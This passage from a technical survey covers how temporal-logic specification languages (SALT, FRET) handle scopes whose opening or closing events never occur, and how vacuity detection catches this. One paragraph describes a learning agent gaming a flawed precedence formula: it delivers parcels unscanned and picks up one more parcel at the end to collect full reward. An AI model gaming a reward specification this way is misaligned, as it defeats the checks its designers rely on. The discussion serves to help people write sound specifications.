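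Traces can also satisfy a property by ending in the exception state instead of following the normal procedure. Phan and colleagues consider a program that satisfies a property only because every trace ends in the exception state, and say the people verifying it would want to know. They leave open how a tool should report this. The same problem arises if no trace leaves the waiting state, a case they do not discuss.

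## SALT and delimiters declared required, weak or optional

None of PROPEL's options covers an opening event that never occurs. *SALT* (2006), by Bauer, Leucker and Streit, presents the Structured Assertion Language for Temporal Logic, a specification language in which the writer must decide how to handle this case for every scope. SALT specifications look a little like computer programs, and a compiler translates each one into an LTL formula that existing model checkers can read.

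Streit (2006), in *Development of a programming-language-like temporal logic specification language*, the thesis that contains SALT's manual, lists the avoidance of implicit assumptions among the design goals. Default meanings make a specification shorter, but its reader may guess them wrongly. The manual's example is a program that has to return a result before it terminates. If the writer enters `assert (eventually result) before term`, the compiler reports an error, because two things are missing. One is whether the state in which the program terminates still belongs to the scope ("inclusive") or not ("exclusive"). The other is what follows if the program never terminates, for which SALT has three keywords:

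- `required`: the delimiter must occur, and the expression is false if it does not.
- `optional`: the property applies only if the delimiter occurs, and the expression is true if it does not.
- `weak`: the delimiter need not occur, but the property applies either way. Without the delimiter, the scope runs to the end of the trace.

With `required`, a program that runs forever violates the specification even if it returns a result. With `optional`, such a program complies even if it never returns one. With `weak`, a program must return a result whether or not it terminates.

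### The translation rules

SALT has three scope operators. The operator `upto` (or `before`) sets a closing event, `from` (or `after`) sets an opening event, and `between` sets both. The table gives Streit's general rules for a scope that includes its opening state and excludes its closing state, as in the catalogue. For some properties, the compiler uses a shorter equivalent formula.

| SALT expression | LTL formula |
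|---|---|
| φ upto required R | F R ∧ (φ stop R) |
| φ upto optional R | F R → (φ stop R) |
| φ upto weak R | φ stop R |
| φ from required Q | ¬Q U (Q ∧ φ) |
| φ from optional Q | ¬Q W (Q ∧ φ) |
| φ between Q, R | (φ upto R) from Q |

"φ stop R" requires φ to hold as if the trace ended just before the first R. LTL has no such operator, so the compiler works ¬R into the temporal operators inside φ. For example, F P becomes ¬R U (P ∧ ¬R), and G ¬P becomes ¬P W R.

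It is easy to make mistakes when translating the scope by hand. Suppose a robot must follow every pickup (Q) with a delivery (P) until it returns to its dock (R). The obvious formula is (Q → F P) W R, but the trace {Q} {R} {P} satisfies it even though the delivery comes after the return. The compiler's version, (Q → (¬R U (P ∧ ¬R))) W R, is false on that trace.

`upto` can take `required`, `weak` or `optional`, but `from` can take only `required` or `optional`. The same limits apply to the delimiters of `between`, so only its closing event can be weak. This makes sense because a scope whose closing event never occurs can continue to the end of the trace. But `from` evaluates φ in the state where Q first occurs, and there is no such state if Q never occurs.

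### Three readings of "no P before R"

In SALT, the earlier rule that a robot must not enter the staff corridor (P) before it has returned to its dock (R) is written `never P upto exclusive … R`, with one of the keywords in place of the ellipsis. Two traces in which R never occurs are enough to distinguish the readings.

| Keyword for R | Formula | { } { } { } | { } {P} { } |
|---|---|---|---|
| required | ¬P U R | violated | violated |
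| weak | ¬P W R | satisfied | violated |
| optional | F R → (¬P U R) | satisfied | satisfied |

On the first trace, the robot stays out of the corridor and never returns, which only the required reading forbids. On the second, it enters the corridor and never returns. The weak reading forbids this entry, but the optional reading, which the catalogue uses, permits it. If R occurs, all three formulas have the same truth value.

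For a property that requires P, declaring the closing event R weak or optional gives different results on a trace where neither event occurs. "Deliver a parcel before returning", with P for delivery and R for return, becomes ¬R U (P ∧ ¬R) if R is weak, and F R → (¬R U (P ∧ ¬R)) if R is optional. A robot that neither delivers nor returns satisfies the optional version but violates the weak one, because strong until requires a state in which P holds. The weak version therefore requires the robot to deliver whether or not it returns. PROPEL's "before R" scope also rules out the trace with neither event if the writer has specified that the action must occur.

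SALT also requires the writer to handle a scope that closes before it begins, as when the robot is already on its dock in the first state. By default, `eventually` is false in such an empty scope, and `always` and `never` are true. A bare proposition has no obvious value there, so the compiler rejects it unless the writer puts `weak` (true) or `required` (false) before it. Writing `weak (eventually P) upto exclusive optional R` adds "R ∨" to the front of the formula. Cabrera Castillos and colleagues later corrected the catalogue's formula for existence "before R" in the same way.

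### Requiring the opening event

An opening event Q can be read as optional or required, and the formulas for the two readings differ in one operator. If Q is optional, the formula is ¬Q W (Q ∧ ψ), where ψ is whatever has to hold from the first Q onwards. If Q is required, it is ¬Q U (Q ∧ ψ). The two formulas agree on every trace in which Q occurs. On a trace without Q, such as the idle trace { } { } { }, only the optional version is true, whatever ψ is.

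When ψ is F P, the required version is equivalent to F(Q ∧ F P), Bryndin's "strong existence" after Q. In SALT, however, the writer can require the opening event for any property, including a prohibition, by changing a keyword.

In Bauer and colleagues' example of `between`, p has to hold between a call and an answer, and both delimiters are optional. They write that without the keyword `optional`, such an interval would have to exist and p would have to hold in it. According to the manual, however, a delimiter with no keyword at all is an error, so a writer who wants the interval to exist has to declare both events `required`.

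Since `between` allows two keywords for the opening event and three for the closing event, "deliver between pickup and return" has six versions.

| Pickup (Q) | Return (R) | { } { } { } | {Q} { } { } | {Q} {P} { } | Events the formula demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| required | required | violated | violated | violated | pickup, delivery, return |
| required | weak | violated | violated | satisfied | pickup, delivery |
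| required | optional | violated | satisfied | satisfied | pickup |
| optional | required | satisfied | violated | violated | none |
| optional | weak | satisfied | violated | satisfied | none |
| optional | optional | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | none |

Only the first two versions require the robot to deliver anything. In the third, the robot has to pick up a parcel but can then carry it indefinitely, because delivery is required only if the robot returns. An author who has just made the opening event required could easily overlook this.

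In the fourth version, the formula can be true even if a required event never occurs. Streit's manual says that the whole expression is false if a `required` event never occurs, but in a `between` expression the `upto` part is nested inside the `from` part. If the pickup is optional and never happens, the `upto` part has no effect, so the robot does not have to return.

The designers of SALT made little use of required opening events. Streit needed only optional opening events and optional or weak closing events to reproduce the catalogue's scopes. In *The Theory and Practice of SALT*, Bauer and Leucker translate several specifications from the catalogue's survey, all with optional opening events. One is the catalogue's lift rule, to which they add a rule that the doors must open within 60 seconds of the call. The added rule catches a lift that never responds to calls, but a lift that nobody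 calls satisfies both rules. Accepting such a lift is as sensible for a model checker here as it was in the catalogue.

### A later Q in place of the first

Streit used the catalogue to test the compiler. He wrote the catalogue's requirements in SALT, each in all five scopes, and used the model checker NuSMV to check whether each compiled formula was equivalent to the catalogue's. Several were not, some because of compiler bugs or misread requirements, and the rest because of mistakes and inconsistencies in the catalogue. For instance, some of the catalogue's formulas for chains of events lacked a check for the closing event.

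Another mistake was in the formula for "S precedes P after Q", which Bauer and colleagues chose as the opening example of their paper:

G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ (¬P W S)).

It seems to say that either Q never occurs, or P does not occur between Q and the first S. But F only needs some state in which Q ∧ (¬P W S) holds, and this need not be the first Q. The authors' counterexample is the sequence q p q s, or {Q} {P} {Q} {S}. In the first state, ¬P W S is false, because a P comes before any S. In the third state Q holds again, and this time S follows without a P in between. The formula is therefore true, although P occurred after the first Q with no S before it. The correction is

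G ¬Q ∨ (¬Q U (Q ∧ (¬P W S))).

Because ¬Q is to the left of the until, only the first Q can open the scope. The corrected formula is equivalent to ¬Q W (Q ∧ (¬P W S)), which is SALT's rule for an optional opening event. Cabrera Castillos and colleagues reported the same fault seven years later.

The catalogue's formula for existence "after Q", G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ F P), has the same shape and is correct, because a P that follows a later Q also follows the first one. For precedence, it matters which Q is used, since a P between the first and second Q lies outside the scope that the second Q opens.

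A learning agent could exploit the mistake. Suppose a robot must scan each parcel (S) before delivering it (P), and an author writes this as "after a pickup, a scan precedes any delivery". Under the catalogue's formula, the robot can pick up a parcel (Q), deliver it unscanned and then pick up another. This trace, {Q} {P} {Q}, satisfies the formula without any scan because ¬P W S holds from the second pickup as long as no further delivery follows. If the reward depends on the formula's truth value at the end of the episode, the robot can deliver parcels unscanned throughout, pick up one more in the last state and still receive the full reward.

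The mistake also makes the formula useless for runtime verification, in which a program called a monitor watches a running system and reports violations. SALT's designers intended the language for this use too. With the catalogue's formula, the monitor could never report a violation, because a later pickup could always make the formula true. With the corrected formula, the first delivery without a scan is a permanent violation, so the monitor can report it.

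This fault concerns only which Q opens the scope, so the idle trace, where Q never occurs, also satisfies the corrected formula. To demand a pickup, the author has to declare Q required, which removes the alternative G ¬Q and leaves ¬Q U (Q ∧ (¬P W S)).

### What a required opening event still permits

A single pickup satisfies the keyword `required`, and `from` applies the property only from the first pickup. To apply the property to every pickup, the writer puts `always` in front of the whole expression. This works with an optional opening event, because G(¬Q W (Q ∧ F P)) is equivalent to the response formula G(Q → F P). With a required opening event, the result is the much stronger formula G(¬Q U (Q ∧ F P)), which requires that in every state a pickup is happening or still to come. An infinite trace must then contain infinitely many pickups, and a finite one must have a pickup and a delivery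 in its last state. A robot that delivers all its parcels and then stays at its dock would violate this formula. Requiring at least one pickup and a delivery after each takes two assertions, `eventually Q` and the response property. SALT also has a counting operator that can set a minimum number of pickups, as in `occurring[>=3] Q`.

The keywords do not restrict when the scope opens. Strong until has no deadline, so the robot can delay the pickup until the last state of a long episode. If ψ is a prohibition, such as keeping the parcel upright, the robot then has almost no time in which to break it. SALT has operators with time limits, and `eventually timed[<=60] Q` requires a pickup within 60 time units. But the language does not allow a time limit on a scope operator, so the writer has to remember to add the deadline as a separate assertion.

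Declaring the pickup required forces the robot to open the scope, but ψ alone determines whether anything useful must happen inside it, and ψ can still hold vacuously. If ψ is ¬P W S, the robot can pick up a parcel and then stand still, because ψ holds if it neither scans nor delivers. If ψ is a response property, such as "answer every customer's request", a scope without requests satisfies it by antecedent failure.

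Streit warns that no scope operator contains an implicit `always`. In the example of the call and the answer, Bauer and colleagues write only `p` and explain that p has to hold within the interval. Under their own translation rules, however, p has to hold only in the state of the call. Covering the whole interval requires `always p`.

SALT's exceptions can cancel the requirement. The operator `accepton` makes a formula true when a given event occurs, unless something has already violated the formula. Its designers meant it for cases such as a communication protocol that a reset message can abort at any time. If an author adds `accepton reset` to a specification with a required pickup, a robot that triggers the reset in the first state satisfies the specification without picking up anything.

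## FRET and scopes tied to operating modes

Engineers who write requirements for aircraft or medical devices often think in modes, such as "in flight" or "landing", which last for a while and can recur. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) ties its scopes to these modes. Engineers write requirements in FRETish, a restricted form of English, and FRET translates them into temporal logic for model checkers and runtime monitors. The formulas reuse SALT's required and optional operators in a past-time form, but the engineer never sees these keywords. An engineer who chooses a scope also decides, perhaps without noticing, what happens if the mode never occurs.

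*A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an aircraft that must warn when another aircraft, called an intruder, has come too close. The requirement has five fields.

| Field | Entry | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | In flight mode | the part of the trace that counts |
| Condition | when horizontal_distance ≤ 250 & vertical_distance ≤ 50 | what triggers the duty (distances in feet) |
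| Component | the aircraft | who has the duty |
| Timing | within 3 seconds | when the response is due |
| Response | satisfy warning_alert | what must be true |

Only the component and the response are compulsory. Without a scope, the requirement covers the whole trace, and without a timing it means "eventually".

### Eight scopes as lists of intervals

Conrad and colleagues define each scope as a list of intervals, much as Bryndin did for the catalogue. They number the states of a finite trace from 0 to n and find the unbroken stretches in which the mode, M, holds. In the trace { } {M} {M} { } {M} { }, those stretches are [1, 2] and [4, 4]. The table gives the intervals for each scope on this trace and on a trace without M. The last column shows what is required by "shall eventually satisfy P", with no condition, if M never occurs.

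| Scope | Intervals on the example trace | Intervals without M | Requirement without M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | [0, 5] | whole trace | P must occur |
| In M | [1, 2], [4, 4] | none | nothing |
| Not in M | [0, 0], [3, 3], [5, 5] | whole trace | P must occur |
| Before M | [0, 0] | whole trace | P must occur |
| After M | [3, 5] | none | nothing |
| Only in M | [0, 0], [3, 3], [5, 5] | whole trace | P must never occur |
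| Only after M | [0, 2] | whole trace | P must never occur |
| Only before M | [1, 5] | none | nothing |

For the three "only" scopes, the intervals are the parts of the trace where FRET forbids P. None of the eight scopes requires M to occur, since each requirement in the table is satisfied by some trace without M.

FRET's "in M" scope resembles the catalogue's "after Q until R", where Q is entering the mode and R is leaving it, so a requirement still applies if the system never leaves the mode.

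"After M" is easier to avoid than the catalogue's "after Q", because it opens only when the first stretch of M has ended. One of the sample requirements in Pressburger (2022), in *FRET Tutorial*, is that after boot mode, the system must immediately prompt for a password. A system that never boots satisfies this, and so does one that hangs while booting. (Conrad and colleagues' prose places the start after the last point in M, but their definition uses the end of the first stretch. A second boot therefore falls inside the scope.)

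The definition of "before M" does not cover a trace without M, but the formula that FRET generates does. Its left endpoint is the first state of the trace, and its right endpoint is the first entry into M. One part of the formula checks the requirement when the right endpoint occurs. The other part applies if no right endpoint has occurred, and checks the requirement from the left endpoint to the end of the trace, so without M it covers the whole trace. One equation in the paper lists "before" among the scopes that have no right endpoint, but the accompanying text lists "only before" instead. This discrepancy makes no difference on a trace without M, because the formula for those scopes also covers the trace from the left endpoint to the end.

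In SALT's terms, M is a weak delimiter here, whereas the catalogue treats the closing event of "before R" as optional.

A condition in the paper's definition of satisfaction would change these results. As printed, the definition accepts a trace only if the scope's list of intervals is not empty. Read literally, this would make an unopened scope a violation, and "in M", "after M" and "only before M" would all demand M. It appears to be a slip. Conrad and colleagues' own proof counts a trace without M as satisfying an "in M" requirement, and they write that a requirement with an empty "after" scope should be trivially true. Anastasia Mavridou, a member of the FRET team, gives a simplified formula that agrees. In Mavridou's slides *Let’s speak FRETish*, a requirement for an autopilot "in cruising mode" becomes

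H(cruising → (altitude_hold → maintain_altitude)),

where H, "historically", is the past-time counterpart of G. An aircraft that never cruises satisfies this formula.

Conrad and colleagues used the theorem prover PVS to prove that FRET's past-time formulas match the intended semantics for all 160 combinations of scope, condition and timing. In the process, they found an error in an earlier description of the translation. For "after M" with a condition and the timing "eventually", the description left out the check that the scope had opened. Under that description, a condition that became true partway through the trace would have required a response even if M had never occurred. FRET's code did contain the check.

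### What the "only" scopes withhold

Pressburger illustrates "only after" with the requirement "Only after arming mode shall the system eventually satisfy fired". FRET turns this into a prohibition on firing from the first state of the trace to the last state of the system's first period in arming mode. If the system never enters arming mode, or enters it and never leaves, the prohibition covers the whole trace. The system doesn't have to fire after arming, so one that never fires satisfies the requirement.

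A system that never enters M avoids a duty under "after M" and gives up nothing, but under "only after M" it gives up the response. That matters only if something else makes the response worth having. Suppose a robot may deliver parcels only after inspection mode. If it has no other reason to deliver, it can skip the inspection without losing anything. If we add "the robot shall eventually satisfy delivered", the robot must deliver, and it can't do so until it has entered and left inspection mode. The robot therefore has to enter inspection mode to meet both requirements, although neither requires this alone.

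The scope "only before M" forbids the response from the first time the system enters M until the end of the trace. In Pressburger's example, a device may be safe to touch only before energized mode. If the device never enters that mode, the requirement forbids nothing. A system that benefits from the response therefore has a reason to avoid M, whereas "only after M" gives it a reason to enter M.

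The strength of the prohibition depends on the timing, because FRET replaces the timing with its dual when it negates the response. "Eventually P" becomes "always not P", the full prohibition described so far. "Always P" becomes "eventually not P", so without M the system only has to make P false once. A writer who adds "always" for emphasis would therefore greatly weaken the prohibition. "Immediately P" forbids P only in the first state of each interval.

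"Only" scopes can also forbid harmless behavior. *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties* discusses the requirement that only in mode M, a signal must be at most 3. It explains that under FRET's semantics, a signal that stays at or below 3 outside M violates this requirement. If M never occurs, the signal has to stay above 3 throughout. A writer who wanted to limit the signal in M and leave it unconstrained elsewhere should have written "in M".

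### Unopened scopes and untriggered conditions

Even when the scope opens, the requirement holds trivially in any interval where its condition never triggers. The condition triggers in any state of the interval where it changes from false to true, and in the first state if it is already true there.

The aircraft requirement can therefore hold vacuously because the aircraft never flies or because no intruder comes close during the flight. In these traces, each state lasts one second, "near" means an intruder is within the limits, and the aircraft never gives a warning.

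| Trace | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| {near} {near} {near} {near} {near} | the scope never opens | satisfied |
| {flight} {flight} {flight} {flight} {flight} | the condition never triggers | satisfied |
| {flight} {flight, near} {flight, near} {flight, near} {flight, near} | the condition triggers in the second state | violated |
| {near} {flight, near} {flight, near} {flight, near} {flight, near} | the condition triggers when the flight starts | violated |
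| {flight} {flight, near} {flight, near} {near} {near} | the flight ends before the deadline | satisfied |

Requiring the aircraft to fly would rule out only the first trace.

The last trace satisfies the requirement because "within 3 seconds" has no effect if the scope closes before the three seconds are up. With "eventually" instead, the same trace would violate the requirement, since the warning would have to come before the flight ended. Although a deadline normally makes a requirement stricter, here it lets a system that controls its own mode avoid the response by leaving the mode before the response is due.

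If the writer omits the condition, FRET treats it as true. The formula for a trigger is

(cond ∧ Y ¬cond) ∨ (cond ∧ left),

where Y means "in the previous state" and "left" marks the first state of the interval. With "true" in place of cond, the first half is always false, because true was never false in the previous state. The second half reduces to "left". An omitted condition therefore triggers exactly once in each interval, at its start. "In carrying mode the robot shall eventually satisfy delivered" creates a duty as soon as the robot picks up a parcel, and the robot can avoid that duty only by never entering carrying mode.

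Newer versions of FRET offer a second kind of condition. According to *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), "upon" triggers when a condition becomes true, while "whenever" requires the response at every point where it is true. The same extension adds a field for probabilities. Mavridou's slides translate a requirement that whenever an error occurs, a rover must avoid collisions from then on with probability above 0.98:

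P≥1[G(error → P>0.98[G ¬collision])].

The outer P≥1 requires the implication to hold with probability 1, and the inner bound applies only after an error. A rover that never has an error therefore satisfies the formula no matter how often it collides.

### "Before" as a scope and as a timing

FRETish also uses "before" as a timing, with a different meaning. Another of Pressburger's examples requires a system to complete its checklist before take-off. With "before" as the timing, take-off is an optional delimiter, so a system that never takes off can skip the checklist. If the writer instead makes "before takeoff mode" the scope and "eventually" the timing, take-off is a weak delimiter, so the system must complete the checklist whether or not it takes off.

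This difference affects a recent set of requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, turned 146 requirements from a hazard analysis into 117 distinct FRETish ones, about 70% of which use the timing "immediately" or "before". One of the original requirements was that the robot should detect when it cannot move a garment and respond appropriately, to avoid prolonged waiting. Chakraborty and colleagues split it in two:

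- If the task fails or takes too long, the robot must immediately register an exception and pause.
- Once it has registered an exception, it must notify the user and ask for input before it continues the task.

Under Conrad and colleagues' semantics for "before", a robot that pauses and never continues satisfies both requirements without notifying anyone. The user may then wait indefinitely, which the original requirement was meant to prevent. Another requirement in the set may rule this out. If the second requirement used a time limit instead of "before", the robot would have to notify the user even if it stayed paused.

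### Scopes and conditions in practice

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, report which options they used in four case studies.

| Case study | Requirements in FRETish | With a scope | With a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine controller | 42 | 4 | 42 |
| Mechanical lung ventilator | 121 | 72 | 70 |
| Inspection rover | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot arm grasping space debris | 20 | 0 | 0 |
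| Total | 211 | 76 | 113 |

Conditions are more common than scopes here, so in these projects an untriggered condition is the more likely source of vacuity. The ventilator accounts for most of the scopes because its documentation describes how the machine switches between modes. Of the 76 scoped requirements, 74 use "in", one uses "after", one uses "before", and none uses an "only" scope. All except the "before" requirement impose nothing if the mode never occurs. The counts also miss five conditional requirements for the robot arm that have an "if" inside the response.

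There is little evidence on how often writers choose the wrong scope. Chakraborty and colleagues spent about ten hours clarifying requirements with an expert on the dressing robot, mainly to decide how to split or merge them, which timing to use and what vague phrases meant. They did not record how many points they clarified, and scopes were not among the main issues.

NASA's tutorials show typical mistakes. Pressburger starts from the rule that an autopilot must maintain altitude whenever the pilot has selected "altitude hold". The first attempt makes the selection a condition and uses the timing "always". This is too strict, because a single selection obliges the autopilot to maintain altitude until the end of the trace, even if the pilot cancels the selection. The second attempt moves the "if" into the response, so that the autopilot must maintain altitude only while altitude hold is selected.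 The third adds the scope "in cruising mode". Each correction brings the requirement closer to what the writer meant, but after the last one, a trace that never enters cruising mode satisfies the requirement vacuously. Mavridou's tutorial *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET* similarly starts with entry into a mode as the condition and ends with the mode as the scope.

A writer who wants to require that the system enter a mode has to state that as a separate response. Farrell and colleagues found this awkward, because "in modeX" reads naturally but FRETish has no built-in way to describe a change to another mode. Their workaround uses a variable that records the current mode, as in "System shall eventually satisfy sys_mode = modeY". They include the condition "if sys_mode = modeX", so modeY is required only if the system is ever in modeX. Without that condition, modeY is always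 required. The scope should use the same variable, as in "while sys_mode = modeY". Otherwise the system could satisfy the requirement by setting the variable to modeY while a scope defined by a different signal stayed closed.

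## How model checking, testing and synthesis find scopes that never opened

When a design violates a property, a model checker returns a trace that shows the violation. Kupferman and Vardi (1999) point out in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* that most tools return only the verdict when the property holds. If the property is that a robot delivers every parcel it picks up, an engineer can't tell from the verdict whether the robot ever picks one up.

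Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa drew attention to the problem in 1997. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote their estimate that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues added that these passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. The estimate is one laboratory's rule of thumb and covers every kind of vacuity, so the share due to unopened scopes is unknown.

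### Replacing part of the formula

To find out whether part of a formula is irrelevant, a tool cannot try every replacement for it, but if the part occurs only once, the hardest one to satisfy is enough. In the catalogue's formula for existence "after Q", G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ F P), the hardest replacement for P is "false":

G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ F false).

Since F false is never true, the formula reduces to G ¬Q. If the robot never picks up a parcel on any trace of the design, both this formula and the original hold, and the tool reports that P, the delivery, is irrelevant. A pickup on even one trace makes the shortened formula fail, and the tool then reports nothing.

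Kupferman and Vardi's general test replaces part of a formula once with "true" and once with "false". If the verdict is the same both times, that part is irrelevant. If the formula already holds, only the replacement that makes it harder to satisfy needs a new run of the model checker. The table shows what remains of several scoped formulas after this replacement of P.

| Property | Formula | P becomes | What remains | The tool reports P as irrelevant if |
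|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | G(Q → F P) | false | G ¬Q | Q never occurs |
| Absence after Q | G(Q → G ¬P) | true | G ¬Q | Q never occurs |
| Existence before R | ¬R W (P ∧ ¬R) | false | G ¬R | R never occurs |
| Existence between Q and R | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬R W (P ∧ ¬R))) | false | G((Q ∧ ¬R) → G ¬R) | no Q has a later R |
| Existence after a required Q | ¬Q U (Q ∧ F P) | false | false | never |

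For "between", the report is the same whether the robot never picks up a parcel or never returns to its dock. Checking G ¬Q separately distinguishes the two cases. In the last row, the report can never appear, because the formula requires both a pickup and a delivery.

The test is less reliable for the delimiters, which often occur several times in a formula. The formula for existence "after Q" contains Q twice. Replacing both by "true" gives F P, and replacing both by "false" gives a formula that is always true. Both results hold on the trace {P} { }, so under the test Q would count as irrelevant. But replacing Q by ¬P gives G P ∨ F(¬P ∧ F P), which is false on that trace, so Q does matter. Gurfinkel and Chechik describe a related weakness of the original definition, in which adding an unrelated proposition to a model can turn a vacuous result into a non-vacuous one. They and others have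 since proposed definitions without this weakness. Replacing P, which occurs only once in each formula in the table, is usually enough to find an unopened scope.

### Witnesses

If G ¬Q fails, the model checker returns a trace on which Q occurs. This trace also satisfies the original property, because every trace of the design does. The engineer can then check whether the rest of this trace, in which the robot picks up a parcel, is as intended.

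Beer and colleagues' method also produces such examples, called interesting witnesses, which are traces that satisfy the property non-vacuously. Every part of the formula must affect whether it holds on the trace. For the response formula G(Q → F P), a witness must violate both G ¬Q, the result of replacing F P with "false", and G F P, the result of replacing Q with "true". The trace {Q} {P} { } violates both. The trace {Q} {P} violates only G ¬Q, because every state has a delivery (P) now or later, so the formula would hold with or without the pickup (Q). A witness for a scoped property must therefore open the scope, but that may not be enough.

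### Test signals

Many systems are too complex for a model checker. No algorithm can settle every verification question about systems whose software controls a continuous physical process, such as cars and medical devices. Engineers instead simulate these systems, record signals such as speed over time, and check each recording against the requirements. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) provides checks for both the requirements and the recordings. Its logic adds time limits to the operators, so F[0,10] means "within 10 seconds" and G[0,30] means "throughout the next 30 seconds".

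Their tool first checks the formulas on their own, without a system. In an earlier study, 20 people from a university and 10 from industry used a graphical editor to formalise ten requirements for a car. Of 87 resulting specifications, 5 were either always true or impossible to satisfy, 9 had a redundant part and 5 were vacuous whatever the system did. The tool can also find a scope that another requirement keeps closed. For example, if a robot must deliver after every pickup but must never pick anything up, the delivery requirement never applies.

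However, these checks accept an ordinary response formula, because some systems satisfy it non-vacuously. Two of the ten requirements in the study differ only in whether they demand the opening event. One says that if the car goes over 80 in the first 40 seconds, its engine speed must stay above 4,000 for the next 30. The other says that the car should go over 80 in that time, and that its engine speed must then stay above 4,000. With "fast" for the car's speed and "revving" for the engine's, they become:

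- G[0,40](fast → G[0,30] revving)
- F[0,40](fast ∧ G[0,30] revving)

A car that stays in the garage satisfies only the upper formula. The formula itself is fine, so the tool has to check recordings to find out whether the car ever went fast.

For each implication, Dokhanchi and colleagues check whether the "if" part was false throughout its effective interval, the period in which it could influence the verdict. The calculation starts with [0,0], since a formula's verdict is its value at time zero, and adds the limits of each temporal operator on the way down to the "if" part. In

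G[1,2](F[3,5] b → G[4,6](c → F[0,2] d)),

the interval for F[3,5] b is [1,2], and the interval for c is [1+4, 2+6], or [5,8]. If c is true only at second 3, it makes no difference to the formula, and the tool correctly reports an antecedent failure.

The method can miss a failure inside a scope. Suppose that for 10 seconds after a pickup, a robot must answer every customer's request within 2 seconds:

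G[0,10](pickup → G[0,10](request → F[0,2] answer)).

If a customer makes a request at second 3 and the robot picks up a parcel at second 8, both events fall within their effective intervals, [0,20] for the request and [0,10] for the pickup. The tool reports no failure, even though the only request came before the scope opened, so the robot never had to answer it. Replacing "answer" with "false" would reveal this, because the formula would still hold.

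Dokhanchi and colleagues use replacement on recordings only to measure which parts of a formula a test covers. They argue that replacement cannot single out vacuous signals, because every signal that satisfies a formula containing an "or" also satisfies one of its replacements. An implication counts as an "or", since Q → P means ¬Q ∨ P. But the signal {Q} {P} { } satisfies G(Q → F P) and violates both replacements, G ¬Q and G F P. Their proof covers only a single moment at which the "or" holds, but under "always", different sides of the "or" can be needed at different times.

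They tried the antecedent check on a simulated automatic transmission. A program ran 30-second simulations to search for inputs that would make the car violate one of four requirements.

| Requirement | Signals in which the "if" part failed | All signals |
|---|---|---|
| No change from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds | 1,989 | 2,000 |
| After shifting into first gear, no shift out of it within 2.5 seconds | 1,994 | 2,000 |
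| If engine speed never exceeds 4,500, the car does not exceed 85 in the first 10 seconds | 97 | 307 |
| Within 10 seconds the car goes over 80, and from then on engine speed stays below 4,500 | 1,996 | 2,000 |

The requirement about shifting into first gear has an "after" scope, which opened in only 6 of 2,000 simulations. The other 1,994 did not test how the transmission behaves after such a shift. A model checker would not have reported vacuity here, because a single trace that opens the scope makes G ¬Q fail. Dokhanchi and colleagues suggest using the results to find starting points from which the "if" part always becomes true.

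The last requirement has a more basic problem. In English, it demands that the car go over 80, but its formula is

F[0,10](speed ≥ 80 → G[0,30](engine speed ≤ 4500)).

Because the implication is inside an "eventually", the whole formula is true if the car's speed is below 80 at any moment in the first 10 seconds. A car that starts from rest satisfies it immediately, even if it later reaches 80 with the engine at full speed. The four signals that passed the antecedent check may therefore satisfy the formula as trivially as the other 1,996. Replacing → with ∧ would correct the formula by requiring the opening event to occur. Dokhanchi and colleagues begin their paper with a similar mistake, made by a survey participant trained in formal logic.

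### Synthesis

A synthesis program takes a formula and builds a system that satisfies it. If a trivial system satisfies the formula, the program may return that system, because the formula is its only information about what the author wanted.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, use an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two clients may use a shared resource. The arbiter must never grant access to both at once, and it must eventually answer each client's requests:

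G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2) ∧ G(r1 → F g1) ∧ G(r2 → F g2).

One correct arbiter ignores the requests and gives each client a grant in every other state. It cannot stop the clients from making requests, and so cannot prevent the duty to respond from arising, but it makes the requests irrelevant. Replacing r1 with "true" gives G F g1, "client 1 keeps receiving grants forever", which this arbiter also satisfies.

An opening event is easier to avoid when the system controls it. In *Synthesizing Skeletons for Reactive Systems*, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2018) start with an arbiter specification whose only rule forbids simultaneous grants. An arbiter that never grants anything satisfies this rule. If we think of a grant to one client as opening a scope in which the other must wait, this arbiter never opens the scope.

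Finkbeiner and Torfah compute a "skeleton" to show specification writers what they have left undecided. It is a diagram of the system's states in which each output is true, false or open, where open means that the specification allows either value. If the only rule is that two clients cannot receive grants at the same time, both grants are open in every state. If the writer adds that each request from client 1 must receive a grant in the next state, client 1's grant is true in that state, so client 2's is false. Both grants stay open in all other states.

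A formula's skeleton does not show whether the formula requires the opening event to occur eventually. Suppose a robot controls both pickup (Q) and delivery (P). Under G(Q → F P), the robot may pick up a parcel or not, and deliver or not, in any state. It has the same choices under ¬Q U (Q ∧ F P), because it can always postpone the required pickup. The two formulas therefore have the same skeleton, with pickup and delivery open in every state, but an idle robot, which never picks up a parcel, satisfies only the first.

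Specification writers can also try to rule out trivial solutions by hand, but they can easily make the rules too strict. Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest changing the arbiter's response rules to G(r1 ↔ F g1) and G(r2 ↔ F g2), so that grants depend on requests. No arbiter can satisfy these rules. If client 1 makes no request in the first state and then makes one in the second, the arbiter must give it a grant in the second state or later. That grant also makes F g1 true in the first state, where r1 is false, which violates the rule. A safer addition is the precedence rule ¬g1 W r1, "no grant before a request", applied again after each grant.

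Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems*, have the synthesis program avoid trivial solutions itself. According to Kress-Gazit and Torfah's summary, a system satisfies a specification non-vacuously if it satisfies the specification but none of its strengthenings, such as the formulas that remain after a hardest replacement. The program therefore looks for a system that meets two kinds of condition:

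- Every trace satisfies the specification.
- For each strengthening, at least one trace violates it.

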